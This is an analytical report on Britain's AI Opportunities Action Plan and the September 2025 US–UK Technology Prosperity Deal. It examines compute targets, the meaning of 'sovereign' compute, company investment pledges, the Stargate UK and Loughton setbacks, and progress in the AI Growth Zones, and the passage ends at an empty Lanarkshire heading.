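# The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal: computing power, AI Growth Zones and sovereign AI

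## What the January 2025 plan asked for and how to measure it

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) that the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the British government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 13 January 2025 with the government's reply. Clifford wanted Britain to have far more computing power for AI, to use AI widely in business and public services, and to be home to companies that build the most advanced systems. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum. Ministers presented the deal and more than £31 billion of company pledges as delivering those aims. Judging that claim requires knowing what Clifford asked for, in what units, by when and from whom.

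### The commission and the government's answer

After Labour won the July 2024 general election, the new Science Secretary, Peter Kyle, gave Clifford the job on 26 July. Clifford was then chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk research, and had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which ITPro's *UK government launches AI 'action plan' to drive national adoption* describes as an international talent investor and startup accelerator. The recommendations were due that September, according to DSIT's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, so they came out about four months late. Under DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: terms of reference* (2024), Clifford reported to Kyle, and officials helped him identify and deal with conflicts of interest. He then became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser to guide the plan's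 implementation, according to *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan* by the law firm A&O Shearman.

The government's publicity said it had accepted all 50 recommendations, and The Independent reported the same. The table in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) lists 47 as agreed outright and two as "partially" agreed: a licensed set of British media for training AI, and visas for graduates of top AI universities. On the remaining one, a reform of copyright rules for text and data mining, ministers only pointed to an open consultation. *UK government launches AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, observed that the "all 50" claim had left some rights holders wondering whether anyone would heed their responses to that consultation.

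None of those three concerns computing power. Ministers answered the recommendations on public compute, data-centre zones and a new AI unit with a plain "agree", but agreement could still mean less than Clifford had asked for. He wanted a long-term infrastructure plan within six months, backed by a ten-year investment commitment. Ministers agreed and promised a ten-year roadmap. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published in July, commits money only up to 2030 and leaves funding after that to later spending reviews.

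### The units

Compute is the processing power used to train AI models and then run them for users. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. According to DSIT, a billion people each doing one sum a second would need 665 years to match one second of work at 21 exaFLOPS. The government counts in "AI exaFLOPS", meaning calculations at the low precision that is enough for AI, so its figures are not comparable with the high-precision scores in the usual supercomputer rankings.

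Data centres, by contrast, are measured in megawatts (MW), the rate at which a site can draw electricity; 1,000MW make a gigawatt (GW). Megawatts can't be converted into computing power at a fixed rate, because each new generation of chips does more calculation per megawatt.

### Three kinds of compute

In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Clifford divided Britain's compute supply into three kinds, gave a reason for wanting each, and conceded that no precise mechanism sets the proportions. He never argued that Britain should own all the compute it uses.

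Sovereign compute is capacity that the public sector owns or allocates. Its purpose is to give the state enough control to direct capacity quickly to national priorities, let academics and startups train models on it, and keep critical services running if the market is disrupted. Clifford expected it to be the smallest part of the UK's total compute.

Domestic compute is computing power in Britain that private companies own and run. The reasons for building it are economic: jobs, investment, new AI-based services, and the security of having the machines in the country. Private and foreign investors would have to pay for most of it.

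International compute is computing power abroad that Britain uses through reciprocal agreements with like-minded countries. It gives researchers access to types of machine that Britain lacks and provides a basis for joint research. Clifford's main example was the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the European supercomputing partnership.

One kind of compute cannot simply replace another. A private data centre in Britain may bring all the benefits Clifford hoped for from domestic compute, but its owner decides who uses the chips. A minister could not lend a university team several thousand of its GPUs for three months unless the state had bought or reserved the capacity.

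### A public resource twenty times larger

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the publicly funded pool of AI supercomputers open to academics, public researchers and smaller companies. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists its first two machines as Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn at Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. Clifford asked the government to expand the AIRR's capacity "by at least 20x by 2030", starting within six months, so that it could train several AI models a year and stay up to date. He also wanted programme directors to have the autonomy to allocate the capacity in large blocks, because he thought spreading it thinly would achieve little.

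Two footnotes in the plan show the basis for the twentyfold target. In one, Clifford assumes that compute requirements will keep growing fourfold a year. That would multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024, between 2025 and 2030, so a twentyfold expansion covers a little over two years of such growth. He wrote that the country must "run to stand still", but on his own assumption 20x would not be enough even for that. The target is better read as the minimum for a useful research facility than as a way of keeping public machines level with the largest private ones.

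In the other footnote, Clifford assumed that by 2030 each pound spent on GPUs would buy eight times as much computation, and each unit of computation would need a quarter of the power. At those rates, twenty times the capacity would cost 2.5 times as much to buy and draw five times the electricity.

In the Roadmap, DSIT turned the multiple into a quantity, an increase from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 in 2030, with over £1 billion to pay for it. The budget depends heavily on cheaper chips. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a £250 million investment backed the first stage of the resource. That is roughly £12 million for each of the 21 exaFLOPS, while a billion pounds for the next 399 comes to about £2.5 million each. The fall of almost four-fifths is within Clifford's eightfold assumption, but the comparison is rough because the two sums may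 not cover the same running costs. DSIT also scheduled most of the spending for later, with about £250 million in the phase beginning in 2025 and about £750 million in the phase beginning in 2027.

The starting year matters more than anything else in the target. Clifford gave no figure for existing capacity. A year after publication, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: infographic* (2026) put it at 2 exaFLOPS in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The arithmetic is then:

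- 420 ÷ 21 = 20, the official multiple, counted from 2025
- 420 ÷ 2 = 210, the multiple counted from 2024
- 20 × 2 = 40, what "20x" would have meant from a 2024 baseline

Ministers made the target much harder by choosing 2025 as the baseline. The wording alone could have been met with 40 exaFLOPS, less than a tenth of the 420 now required. The infographic lists the tenfold rise between 2024 and 2025 as an achievement, and it was a real gain for researchers, but it came before the baseline and so doesn't count towards the twentyfold target. Isambard-AI and Dawn, the machines that make up the 21 exaFLOPS, were also under way before Clifford reported, since DSIT named both in its response on the day the plan came out. The response also promised a new supercomputer, with a site and suppliers to be settled in 2025. It would at least double the resource, and doubling would bring the total to 42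 exaFLOPS, a tenth of the target.

The Roadmap's other large sum, up to £750 million for a national supercomputer at Edinburgh, should be counted separately. Clifford left non-AI supercomputing out of his review, except to urge the government to settle the matter soon. The Edinburgh machine will replace ARCHER2, an older system for scientific modelling. It will also run AI work, but DSIT budgeted for it separately from the AIRR. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, is to invest the money, and the planned opening was in 2027.

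### What "sovereign" came to mean

Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource (AIRR). In the opening pages of its response, DSIT described this as expanding "our sovereign compute capacity by at least 20x by 2030", and Kyle used nearly the same words in his written statement to Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The change in wording is harmless under Clifford's definition, because sovereign compute is public compute and the AIRR is the main part of it.

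Six months later, DSIT widened the definition in its Roadmap. In practice, sovereignty now meant ensuring that the AIRR and the AI Growth Zones produce capacity that is in the UK and in line with national goals, and it did not require self-sufficiency. Companies will own most of what is built in the zones, so a private data centre filled with American chips and serving an American company's customers can count as sovereign under the Roadmap's definition but as domestic compute under Clifford's. The term's use has continued to shift. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reported a "sovereign compute strategy" intended to support British AI startups.

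The sounder test counts only computing capacity "owned and/or allocated by the public sector", in Clifford's phrase. If all private machines counted, a single large project might take Britain past a twentyfold increase without giving universities any more GPU hours. Capacity need not be publicly owned to count, as long as a public body decides who uses it. On that condition, the test includes the cloud capacity DSIT plans to buy for the AIRR and the AIRR machines it plans to let private partners build and perhaps operate.

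### AI Growth Zones

Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones for privately owned compute. In these areas the government would speed up planning approval and the supply of clean power to attract data centres. He suggested post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland, where there is spare energy capacity, and asked ministers to name at least one zone quickly. He set no number of zones, no size and no completion date. The government's response gave details of one zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, where a private partner would start with 100MW and plan for 500MW. DSIT also wanted dedicated public-sector capacity at Culham, which would make it a site for two of Clifford's three kinds of compute.

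The Roadmap gave firmer figures. DSIT aimed for a core group of sites each able to serve at least 500MW of demand by 2030, with one growing beyond 1GW, but did not say how many sites make a core group. It also aimed to confirm the first zones and begin development by the end of 2025. The Roadmap forecasts that Britain will need 6GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, about three times the data-centre capacity available in mid-2025. This forecast is not a target, and sites outside the zones would also help to meet the need.

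The government designates the zones and can ease planning and grid access, but private developers have to find the money, chips and customers, so ministers could do their whole part without a data centre being built. Designations and pledged investment are therefore poor measures of delivery, but the January 2026 infographic used both, listing five designated zones and £68 billion of pledges. "Able to serve" 500MW is somewhat ambiguous, since a site might have a grid connection but no computers. Clifford wanted compute that people in Britain can use, and a zone delivers that when its data centre is drawing power and running chips.

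### "An AI maker, not an AI taker"

Clifford's last recommendation was for a unit called UK Sovereign AI, with the power to work with companies and a mandate to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. He argued that the market alone would not fund a new challenger in the next two or three years because the leading firms were so far ahead. The state would have to be more active, he said, on the model of Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. The unit would offer investment, sites for compute, public data, help with recruiting, and contact with the security services. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed.

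Ministers agreed, but DSIT's response listed four methods and omitted direct investment, which had been first on Clifford's list. The Roadmap then included up to £500 million of investment, in partnership with the state-owned British Business Bank, and a reserved share of the AIRR. That sum is small compared with the more than $300 billion that DSIT says the largest cloud companies had committed to compute in 2025 alone.

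This aim is the hardest to test because Clifford attached no number to it. He wrote of "national champions" at the frontier by the end of the decade, but he counted DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, among the local winners. DSIT was looser still in the Roadmap, where it listed partnerships with Anthropic, an American company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, as ways to gain a UK "stake" (DSIT's quotation marks) in frontier AI. Opening a funded unit satisfies the wording of the recommendation, but its purpose is to have frontier companies that are British-owned, or in which Britain holds shares or has an enforceable say.

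### The measures

Responsibility for these tasks has moved since 2025. The Starmer government has left office, and Salmon reported that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) published the first official evaluation of the AIRR in November 2026. The table names the body that first took on each task, and BIST where it has since appeared.

| Aim | Measure of delivery | Date | Responsible |
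|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the AI Research Resource at least 20-fold | 420 AI exaFLOPS that public bodies own or allocate, up from 21 in 2025 | 2030 | DSIT, now BIST |
| Start the AI Growth Zones | First zones confirmed and development begun | End of 2025 | DSIT, with private developers |
| Bring the zones to full scale | Working data centres of at least 500MW at each core site, and one site above 1GW | 2030 | Private developers, with government help on planning and power |
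| Make Britain "an AI maker" | A working unit with up to £500 million; beyond that, British ownership of, or enforceable influence over, frontier companies | Unit: details due spring 2025; champions: end of the decade | DSIT, with the British Business Bank |

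## What the September 2025 deal promised and what became of the pledges

The Technology Prosperity Deal and the £31 billion of company pledges are separate. The two governments signed the deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, two days after the British government published the list of pledges. The deal is a memorandum, and no company is a party to it or named in it. News coverage often merged the deal and the pledges. Reuters, in ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025), valued the deal at $40 billion, although it commits no money.

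### The memorandum

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. On AI, the governments "intend to collaborate closely in the build-out of powerful AI infrastructure" and to help researchers get access to compute. Most concretely, the two countries could allocate time on the AI Research Resource and its American counterpart to joint research programmes, using existing review procedures. This is close to what Clifford called international compute. The governments also intend to promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and to have their AI testing institutes work more closely together.

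The memorandum mentions no growth zone, quantity of compute or number of GPUs, and its AI passages have no dates. Its nuclear passages are more specific. Reactor design reviews are to take no more than two years and site licences one year, and both countries are to stop depending on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, from the trade association BritishAmerican Business, counts 27 separate commitments in the memorandum. But *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), from the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls the text "relatively light on detail" and notes that neither government had to change particular laws or provide specific funding.

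Under Section III, the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to any spending. Either government can leave, on 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree a date. The memorandum also takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade agreement the two countries reached in May 2025. A dispute over food standards or tax could therefore hold up work on AI research, as happened within three months.

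### The suspension

British officials confirmed on 15 December 2025 that Washington had suspended the deal the week before, according to Michael West Media's *US suspends technology deal with Britain* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times story. American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. They were also frustrated by Britain's online safety rules and its digital services tax, according to a New York Times report cited by Reuters. The tax takes 2% of what large search, social media and marketplace companies earn from British users, and the chancellor had just confirmed that it would stay. It raises about £800 million a year, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, which quoted a British official describing the American move as "hardball negotiating". Peter Kyle, who had commissioned Clifford's plan and was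 by then Trade Secretary, had been in the United States that week urging progress.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the official American position in a post that appears in China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025). He cited Section III and said he hoped to resume work once Britain had made "substantial progress" on its trade commitments. Section III does not make Britain alone responsible for that progress.

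British ministers avoided the word "suspended". In Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), a record of written questions and answers, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that the memorandum was not binding. When an MP asked later that month whether the deal was suspended, Narayan said he looked forward to "resuming work", which more or less concedes that it was. Talks restarted in February, according to a Financial Times report cited in Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026).

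The clearest sign of progress would be the ministerial working group that the governments intended to set up within six months of the memorandum taking effect. Counted from the signature, those six months ended in March 2026. An MP asked about the group's membership that spring, and Narayan replied in April that discussions with Washington included "future governance and delivery timelines", according to Parallel Parliament. The June answer in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) mentions only continuing ministerial-level discussions. Neither answer names a member of the group or gives a date for the memorandum taking effect.

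By late October 2026 Kirkwood judged the revival "partial", with the digital services tax and online safety still unresolved. Starmer's ministers had insisted in December 2025 that neither was negotiable. The new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has been more flexible, at least on tax. After Washington threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes, his government signalled in August that it might reconsider Britain's, Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. In Politico's narrower account, which Kirkwood also cites, Britain would replace the tax once an international solution existed. Britain may therefore have to give up the tax's substantial annual revenue to revive the deal, although the memorandum does not oblige Washington to spend anything.

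### What the £31 billion contains

The memorandum had never bound the companies, so the suspension did not release them from their pledges. *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, a UK Government press release of 16 September 2025, lists the pledges and states that investments worth £31 billion "have been injected into the UK today". The investments were only announced that day, and some of the spending was planned for as late as 2030.

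| Company | Pledge | What the money covers | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22bn | Infrastructure and operations, 2025–2028 | New total, but its named project dated from January 2025 |
| Google | £5bn | Construction, research and engineering over two years | Included a data centre that was ready to open |
| CoreWeave | £1.5bn | Data-centre capacity and operations | Addition to £1bn from the previous year |
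| Salesforce | £1.4bn | Its British business, including research teams, to 2030 | Addition to a $4bn pledge of 2023 |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1bn | AI computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire | No earlier pledge in the release |
| BlackRock | £0.5bn | Data centres for businesses | No earlier pledge in the release |
| Scale AI | £39m | Larger London headquarters and more staff | No earlier pledge in the release |

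The items add up to about £31.4 billion. The government credited "American tech firms" with more than £31 billion, but the total exceeds that only if it includes AI Pathfinder, a British company.

Much of the pledged money is not for construction or equipment. Capital spending made up $15 billion of Microsoft's $30 billion, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). The other half, about £11 billion, is more than a third of the £31 billion total. Google's figure also covers research and engineering, including work at its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Salesforce, which sells business software, promised research teams, not data centres. Microsoft's capital spending and the full pledges from Google, CoreWeave, AI Pathfinder and BlackRock add up to £19 billion, or about 60% of the total. The true share for construction and equipment must be lower, because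 Google's and CoreWeave's figures include other costs.

Some of the best-known companies made pledges with no stated value. The government announced that Nvidia and its partners would deploy 120,000 GPUs in Britain, up to 60,000 of them through Nscale, a British company that builds and rents out AI data centres. It did not state the cost of the chips or the value of Stargate UK, OpenAI's project with Nvidia and Nscale. OpenAI later paused the project, but the effect on the £31 billion can't be calculated without that figure.

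A pledge adds to British capacity only if the company had not already promised the money and would not have spent it anyway. The government was fairly careful to exclude money already promised. It mentioned Amazon's £8 billion and Oracle's $5 billion as renewed commitments but left them out of its total, and it counted only the new portions of the Salesforce and CoreWeave pledges.

It is more doubtful that the deal prompted the spending, especially for the two largest items. Google announced the opening of a data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire, so construction must have begun well before the deal. Google would also have had to pay for DeepMind's research without the deal. Microsoft's four-year spending period began in 2025, before the announcement, and the one project it named was a supercomputer at Loughton in Essex. Nscale had already announced that site in January 2025, and the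 September announcement added only Microsoft as a customer.

### The other national totals

At least four other figures circulate alongside the £31 billion, and they overlap. Ministers announced £14 billion of private investment with Clifford's plan in January 2025, including Nscale's pledge for Loughton. The £44 billion in the September press release is the government's total for AI and technology investment since it took office. The £150 billion from the state visit covers investment across the economy, much of it outside technology. DSIT's January 2026 infographic put pledges at £68 billion. The European's *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge* gave a still larger figure.

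Adding these figures together would be misleading. The £44 billion and the £31 billion came to £75 billion in September 2025, but DSIT listed only £68 billion four months later, so either pledges had dropped out or officials had changed what they were counting. Loughton also appears twice, in the £14 billion through Nscale and in the £31 billion through Microsoft, which was to rent computers there. Microsoft's rent would have helped pay for Nscale's investment.

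### Stargate UK

Ministers and companies both presented the pledges as carrying out the January plan. The government said the 120,000 GPUs would boost Britain's status as "an AI maker", a slogan Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, also used. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) made the most direct link, promising that the project would help "deliver on the country's national AI Opportunities Action Plan".

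OpenAI and the government had already signed a separate memorandum in July 2025 about exploring Britain's infrastructure needs and speeding up the use of AI. The commitments included looking at uses of AI in public services and helping to develop sovereign AI capability. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* notes that OpenAI was careful to call them non-binding too.

Stargate UK was meant to run OpenAI's models on machines in Britain for customers who need their data and computing to stay under British jurisdiction, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. Nscale would provide the capacity at several sites. The only one named was Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, part of the new North East growth zone. OpenAI promised only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, meaning it would consider buying or renting them. The number could reach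 31,000 over time.

On 9 April 2026, just after that quarter ended, OpenAI paused Stargate UK. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. Bloomberg linked the decision to OpenAI's efforts to control spending before a stock market listing.

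Observers disagreed about which reason mattered. The regulatory complaint was mainly about copyright. Ministers had favoured letting AI companies train on protected works, but after fierce opposition from musicians and other artists they decided in March 2026 to keep such works closed to AI training for the time being. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" to blame regulation, since European countries had similar copyright problems. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely causes. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the government, thought both of OpenAI's stated reasons were real but incomplete. He pointed to the coming share sale, fragile chip supplies and doubts about how quickly AI would pay off, and suggested that the pause might also put pressure on ministers to offer clearer support.

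The copyright explanation is the weakest, because Stargate UK was for running models that OpenAI had already trained. Copyright rules could affect how welcome the company felt in Britain, but they would not have stopped it from renting GPUs in North Tyneside. Electricity prices directly affect the cost of running such a site, but they were already known in September 2025, so they do not by themselves explain why OpenAI changed its mind in seven months.

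There was little work on the ground to pause. Cobalt Park already had about 35MW of data-centre capacity, but Computer Weekly found no planning applications for more and no construction. In July, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Guardian investigation which found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. Companies sometimes leave site visits to the firm that will build the data centre, but the government had presented this one as a national investment in a press release.

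OpenAI has said the project is paused, not cancelled. By October 2026, however, Agence France-Presse (AFP) was reporting that OpenAI had withdrawn (*Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026), and Kirkwood was writing of abandoned pledges.

### Loughton

Plans for the Loughton project were further advanced. Nscale had pledged £2 billion to build the data centre, which Starmer once called the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre". Microsoft would rent the capacity for a supercomputer. Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026) gives its size as 23,040 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Isambard-AI has less than a quarter as many chips. Loughton and Stargate UK, at its full 31,000 GPUs, would together have accounted for about 54,000 of the 60,000 GPUs that Nscale was to deploy.

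In March 2026 the site was still due to open that year, with its electricity supply arriving by December. An earlier Guardian investigation, which Stan also describes, had found a scaffolding yard on the supercomputer site and no evidence of construction. By July, The Next Web was reporting that Nscale could not get the power to switch the centre on, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). On 3 October, Cawley's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026) reported that the wait would last years. Two weeks later, the Telegraph reported that the site would be connected to the grid in the 2030s and that Microsoft was leaving, according to Dina's *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (2026).

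Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal on 19 October. It had been the only customer Nscale had publicly announced for the site (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). Nscale said it was still committed to Loughton, was looking for other sources of power, and was considering expanding elsewhere in Britain. It blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said its other contracts were unaffected.

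That last claim is plausible. Nscale was preparing to sell shares in New York, and its prospectus disclosed $44 billion of agreements with Microsoft running to 2033. Loughton was a small part of that total, according to AFP's source. The companies' continuing projects are in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Losing Loughton may matter little to Nscale's investors, particularly beside the $1 billion the company lost in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million. Britain will go without the largest computer in the September announcement at least until Nscale finds both electricity and a tenant.

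OpenAI had complained about the price of electricity, but at Loughton the problem was getting a grid connection at all. Ingham reports that the capacity in contracted offers for new grid connections rose from 41GW in November 2024 to 125GW in June 2025, and that data centres accounted for at least 80GW. DSIT's forecast for AI data centres in 2030 is 6GW, so most of the projects in the queue are probably speculative. In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed making large data-centre developers pay a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection. Developers would get the fee back when the site received power and lose it if they left the queue early. The consultation closed in September, too late to help the Loughton project.

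Microsoft has not formally reduced its £22 billion pledge. The company told AFP that its decision "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale, but that statement does not reaffirm what it will spend in Britain. The BBC reported that part of the £22 billion was for the Loughton supercomputer, the one large project that had made the pledge possible to follow. Microsoft could spend that part at another British site, but without a public breakdown nobody outside the company can check.

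### The other pledges

Google's data centre at Waltham Cross is the clearest example of a project that has opened, but it was already finished when Google made its pledge. Google has until about September 2027 to spend its £5 billion, Microsoft has until 2028 and Salesforce has until 2030, so it is too early to say they have broken their promises. CoreWeave, AI Pathfinder and BlackRock are harder to hold to account, because the September press release gave no completion dates for their data centres.

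The government also did not describe any system for tracking the money. When an MP asked in October 2025 how officials were monitoring delivery of the partnerships, Narayan mentioned only the planned ministerial working group, which was to oversee joint work between the two governments rather than spending by companies (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2025).

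## Checking the AI Growth Zones: from designation to working data centres

The AI Growth Zones are easier to check than the company pledges, because each is a place with a planning authority and a grid connection. In January 2026, DSIT planned to designate a few more zones. In the House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres*, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) still counted only the original five on 23 November.

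### How a zone works

Applicants for a zone apply formally to the government. The main test is electricity. Applicants have to show that a site can support at least 500MW of AI infrastructure, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. Ministers then announce the designation, after which the site can expect help with getting planning permission and a grid connection, though the designation itself grants neither.

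Very little of that help existed when Britain and the United States signed the deal in September 2025. Ministers could already protect land from competing development and take over planning decisions from councils. They had also promised an engineering service to speed up grid connections, but it had not started. Within a week of the signing, they set up a taskforce to coordinate work in the newest zone (DSIT, *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched*). DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, published in November 2025, set out the rest, but much of it was a promise to consult or legislate.

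DSIT called grid connections the "single biggest blocker". It proposed giving zones priority for capacity freed when other projects left the connection queue, and letting network companies reserve capacity for a zone at a particular connection point. It would also look at letting developers build their own high-voltage lines. DSIT expected the whole package to get power to sites up to five years sooner. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (January 2026) reported that developers routinely waited eight to ten years, particularly around London and the South East, so some would still wait three to five years even if the package saved the full five.

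The electricity discount depends on where a zone is. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry, which adds to the cost of running the system. A data centre nearby can use some of that power, and DSIT plans to pass on the savings. Data centres in the zones would pay up to £24 less per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 less in Cumbria and £14 less in the North East. The discounts are due to start in April 2027 if Parliament passes the legislation in time, so no zone has had one yet.

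DSIT estimates that a 500MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year. At the Scottish rate, that implies a centre running at about three-quarters of full power all year. The same centre would save about £47 million in the North East. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank that Clark and colleagues cite, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. A discount of £24 per MWh could close that gap only if the British price were £32 per MWh or less, and industrial users pay far more than that.

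Planning reform took about a year. In November 2025 DSIT promised to consult on national guidance favouring AI data centres and to spend £4.5 million on specialists to help councils assess them. It also wanted to let the largest projects use the national infrastructure process, in which a minister decides. The regulations still needed a minister's final approval when the law firm Burges Salmon wrote *Data centres AI Growth Zones in planning*. By November 2026 developers could use the national process, and English councils had to give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres, according to Clark and colleagues.

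The package also offered each zone up to £5 million in initial funding for local AI adoption, research and start-ups. From April 2027, English councils are to keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, which DSIT estimated at £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. An AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit, due to start work in January 2026, was to find and assess new sites and give every designated zone an account manager and a taskforce.

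Not every zone gets all of this. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* points out that the specific planning reforms are for English authorities. The discounts are for Scotland and northern England, so only the North East qualifies for both. The two Welsh zones qualify for neither, although they can still get help with grid connections.

### The five zones

| Zone | Designated | Companies and promises | Progress by late 2026 |
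|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025 | A private partner to start with 100MW and plan for 500MW | One relevant planning permission in the district in 2025 |
| North East (Blyth and Cobalt Park) | September 2025 | Blackstone and QTS: up to ten data centres at Blyth. Nscale, OpenAI and Nvidia: Stargate UK at Cobalt Park | Blyth has planning permission; OpenAI has paused Stargate UK |
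| North Wales (Anglesey and Trawsfynydd) | November 2025 | 3,450 jobs, with small nuclear reactors planned nearby | Data Centre Review reported no new projects in August |
| South Wales (including Bridgend and Newport) | Late 2025 | Vantage: data-centre campuses | Nebius has agreed to install AI equipment at Newport |
| Lanarkshire | January 2026 | DataVita and CoreWeave: up to 500MW | £300 million of finance for one expansion and one new data centre |

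In January 2026, only one of the four zones that then existed had begun preparing the ground, according to City AM. That August, Data Centre Review published figures from planning records that the property data firm Search Acumen had obtained through a freedom of information request. South Oxfordshire, which includes Culham, granted eight relevant permissions in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025, the year Culham became a zone. The wait for a grid connection is less of an excuse at Culham than elsewhere, because a large fusion experiment closed there and freed up its electrical equipment. North Tyneside, which includes Cobalt Park, granted ten permissions in 2025, up from four, but many of those projects were under way before September.

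Counting planning permissions is a crude test, since one can cover a whole campus and another a minor alteration. Andrew Lloyd, Search Acumen's managing director, also thought developers might be putting off planning fees until they were surer of grid connections, government policy and customers. The most solid progress in Wales is Vantage's agreement with Nebius, which rents out AI computing. It was the first commercial commitment announced in the South Wales zone.

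### The North East

The government announced the North East zone on 16 September 2025, the same day as the company pledges. The UK Government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* promised more than 5,000 jobs and up to £30 billion of private investment. The North East Combined Authority's version, published under the same title, says Blackstone, an American investment company, had "already committed" £10 billion to a site at Cambois, near Blyth. It describes the other £20 billion as "potential" investment from future partners.

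Blackstone's £10 billion data-centre project at Blyth is older than both the deal and Clifford's plan. Corner (2026) reports in *Is Blyth's data centre another false dawn?* that the start-up Britishvolt planned to build a battery factory on the site with 3,000 jobs, but collapsed in January 2023. A buyer then failed to pay in full, and in 2024 the receivers sold the land to Blackstone for the campus.

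No investor has committed the £20 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked DSIT about the figure in a freedom of information request for its October 2026 report, *Zoned Out*. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a commentary by a blogger who advised on *Zoned Out*, reports that DSIT described the figure as an estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. Officials had therefore estimated the cost of building enough data centres to use the available power.

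Spotlight on Corruption also found that ten large data centres in the area had received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the designation, and that nobody was planning to build more. EuropeanPowell concludes that the zone "renamed an existing project". That is a fair description of Blyth in September 2025, but not of Cobalt Park, where Stargate UK was new.

The government's press release did say "up to" £30 billion, and the North East Combined Authority's *AI Growth Zone prospectus* counts only £10 billion as committed. Designation could still help at Blyth, where planning work was continuing. Place North East's *AI growth zone announced for North East* reported that consultants had submitted an application for the first phase only that August. QTS, which will run the campus, may get its later buildings connected sooner and pay less for electricity. But Blackstone chose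 the site before the government offered any discount, so some of the discount may reward a decision it had already made.

The jobs figure has similar problems. The government had already promised 4,000 jobs from the Blyth project in September 2024. When Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked where that number came from, ministers said it came from Northumberland County Council, according to the campaign group Foxglove (2026). EuropeanPowell reports that DSIT has since acknowledged, in reply to a request from Foxglove, that both the 4,000 and the 5,000 came from the developer. A minister's breakdown gave 1,600 direct jobs, of which 1,200 were in construction. That leaves 400 permanent jobs on the site, or one for every £25 million invested. Clark and colleagues also give a figure of 400.

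### Lanarkshire

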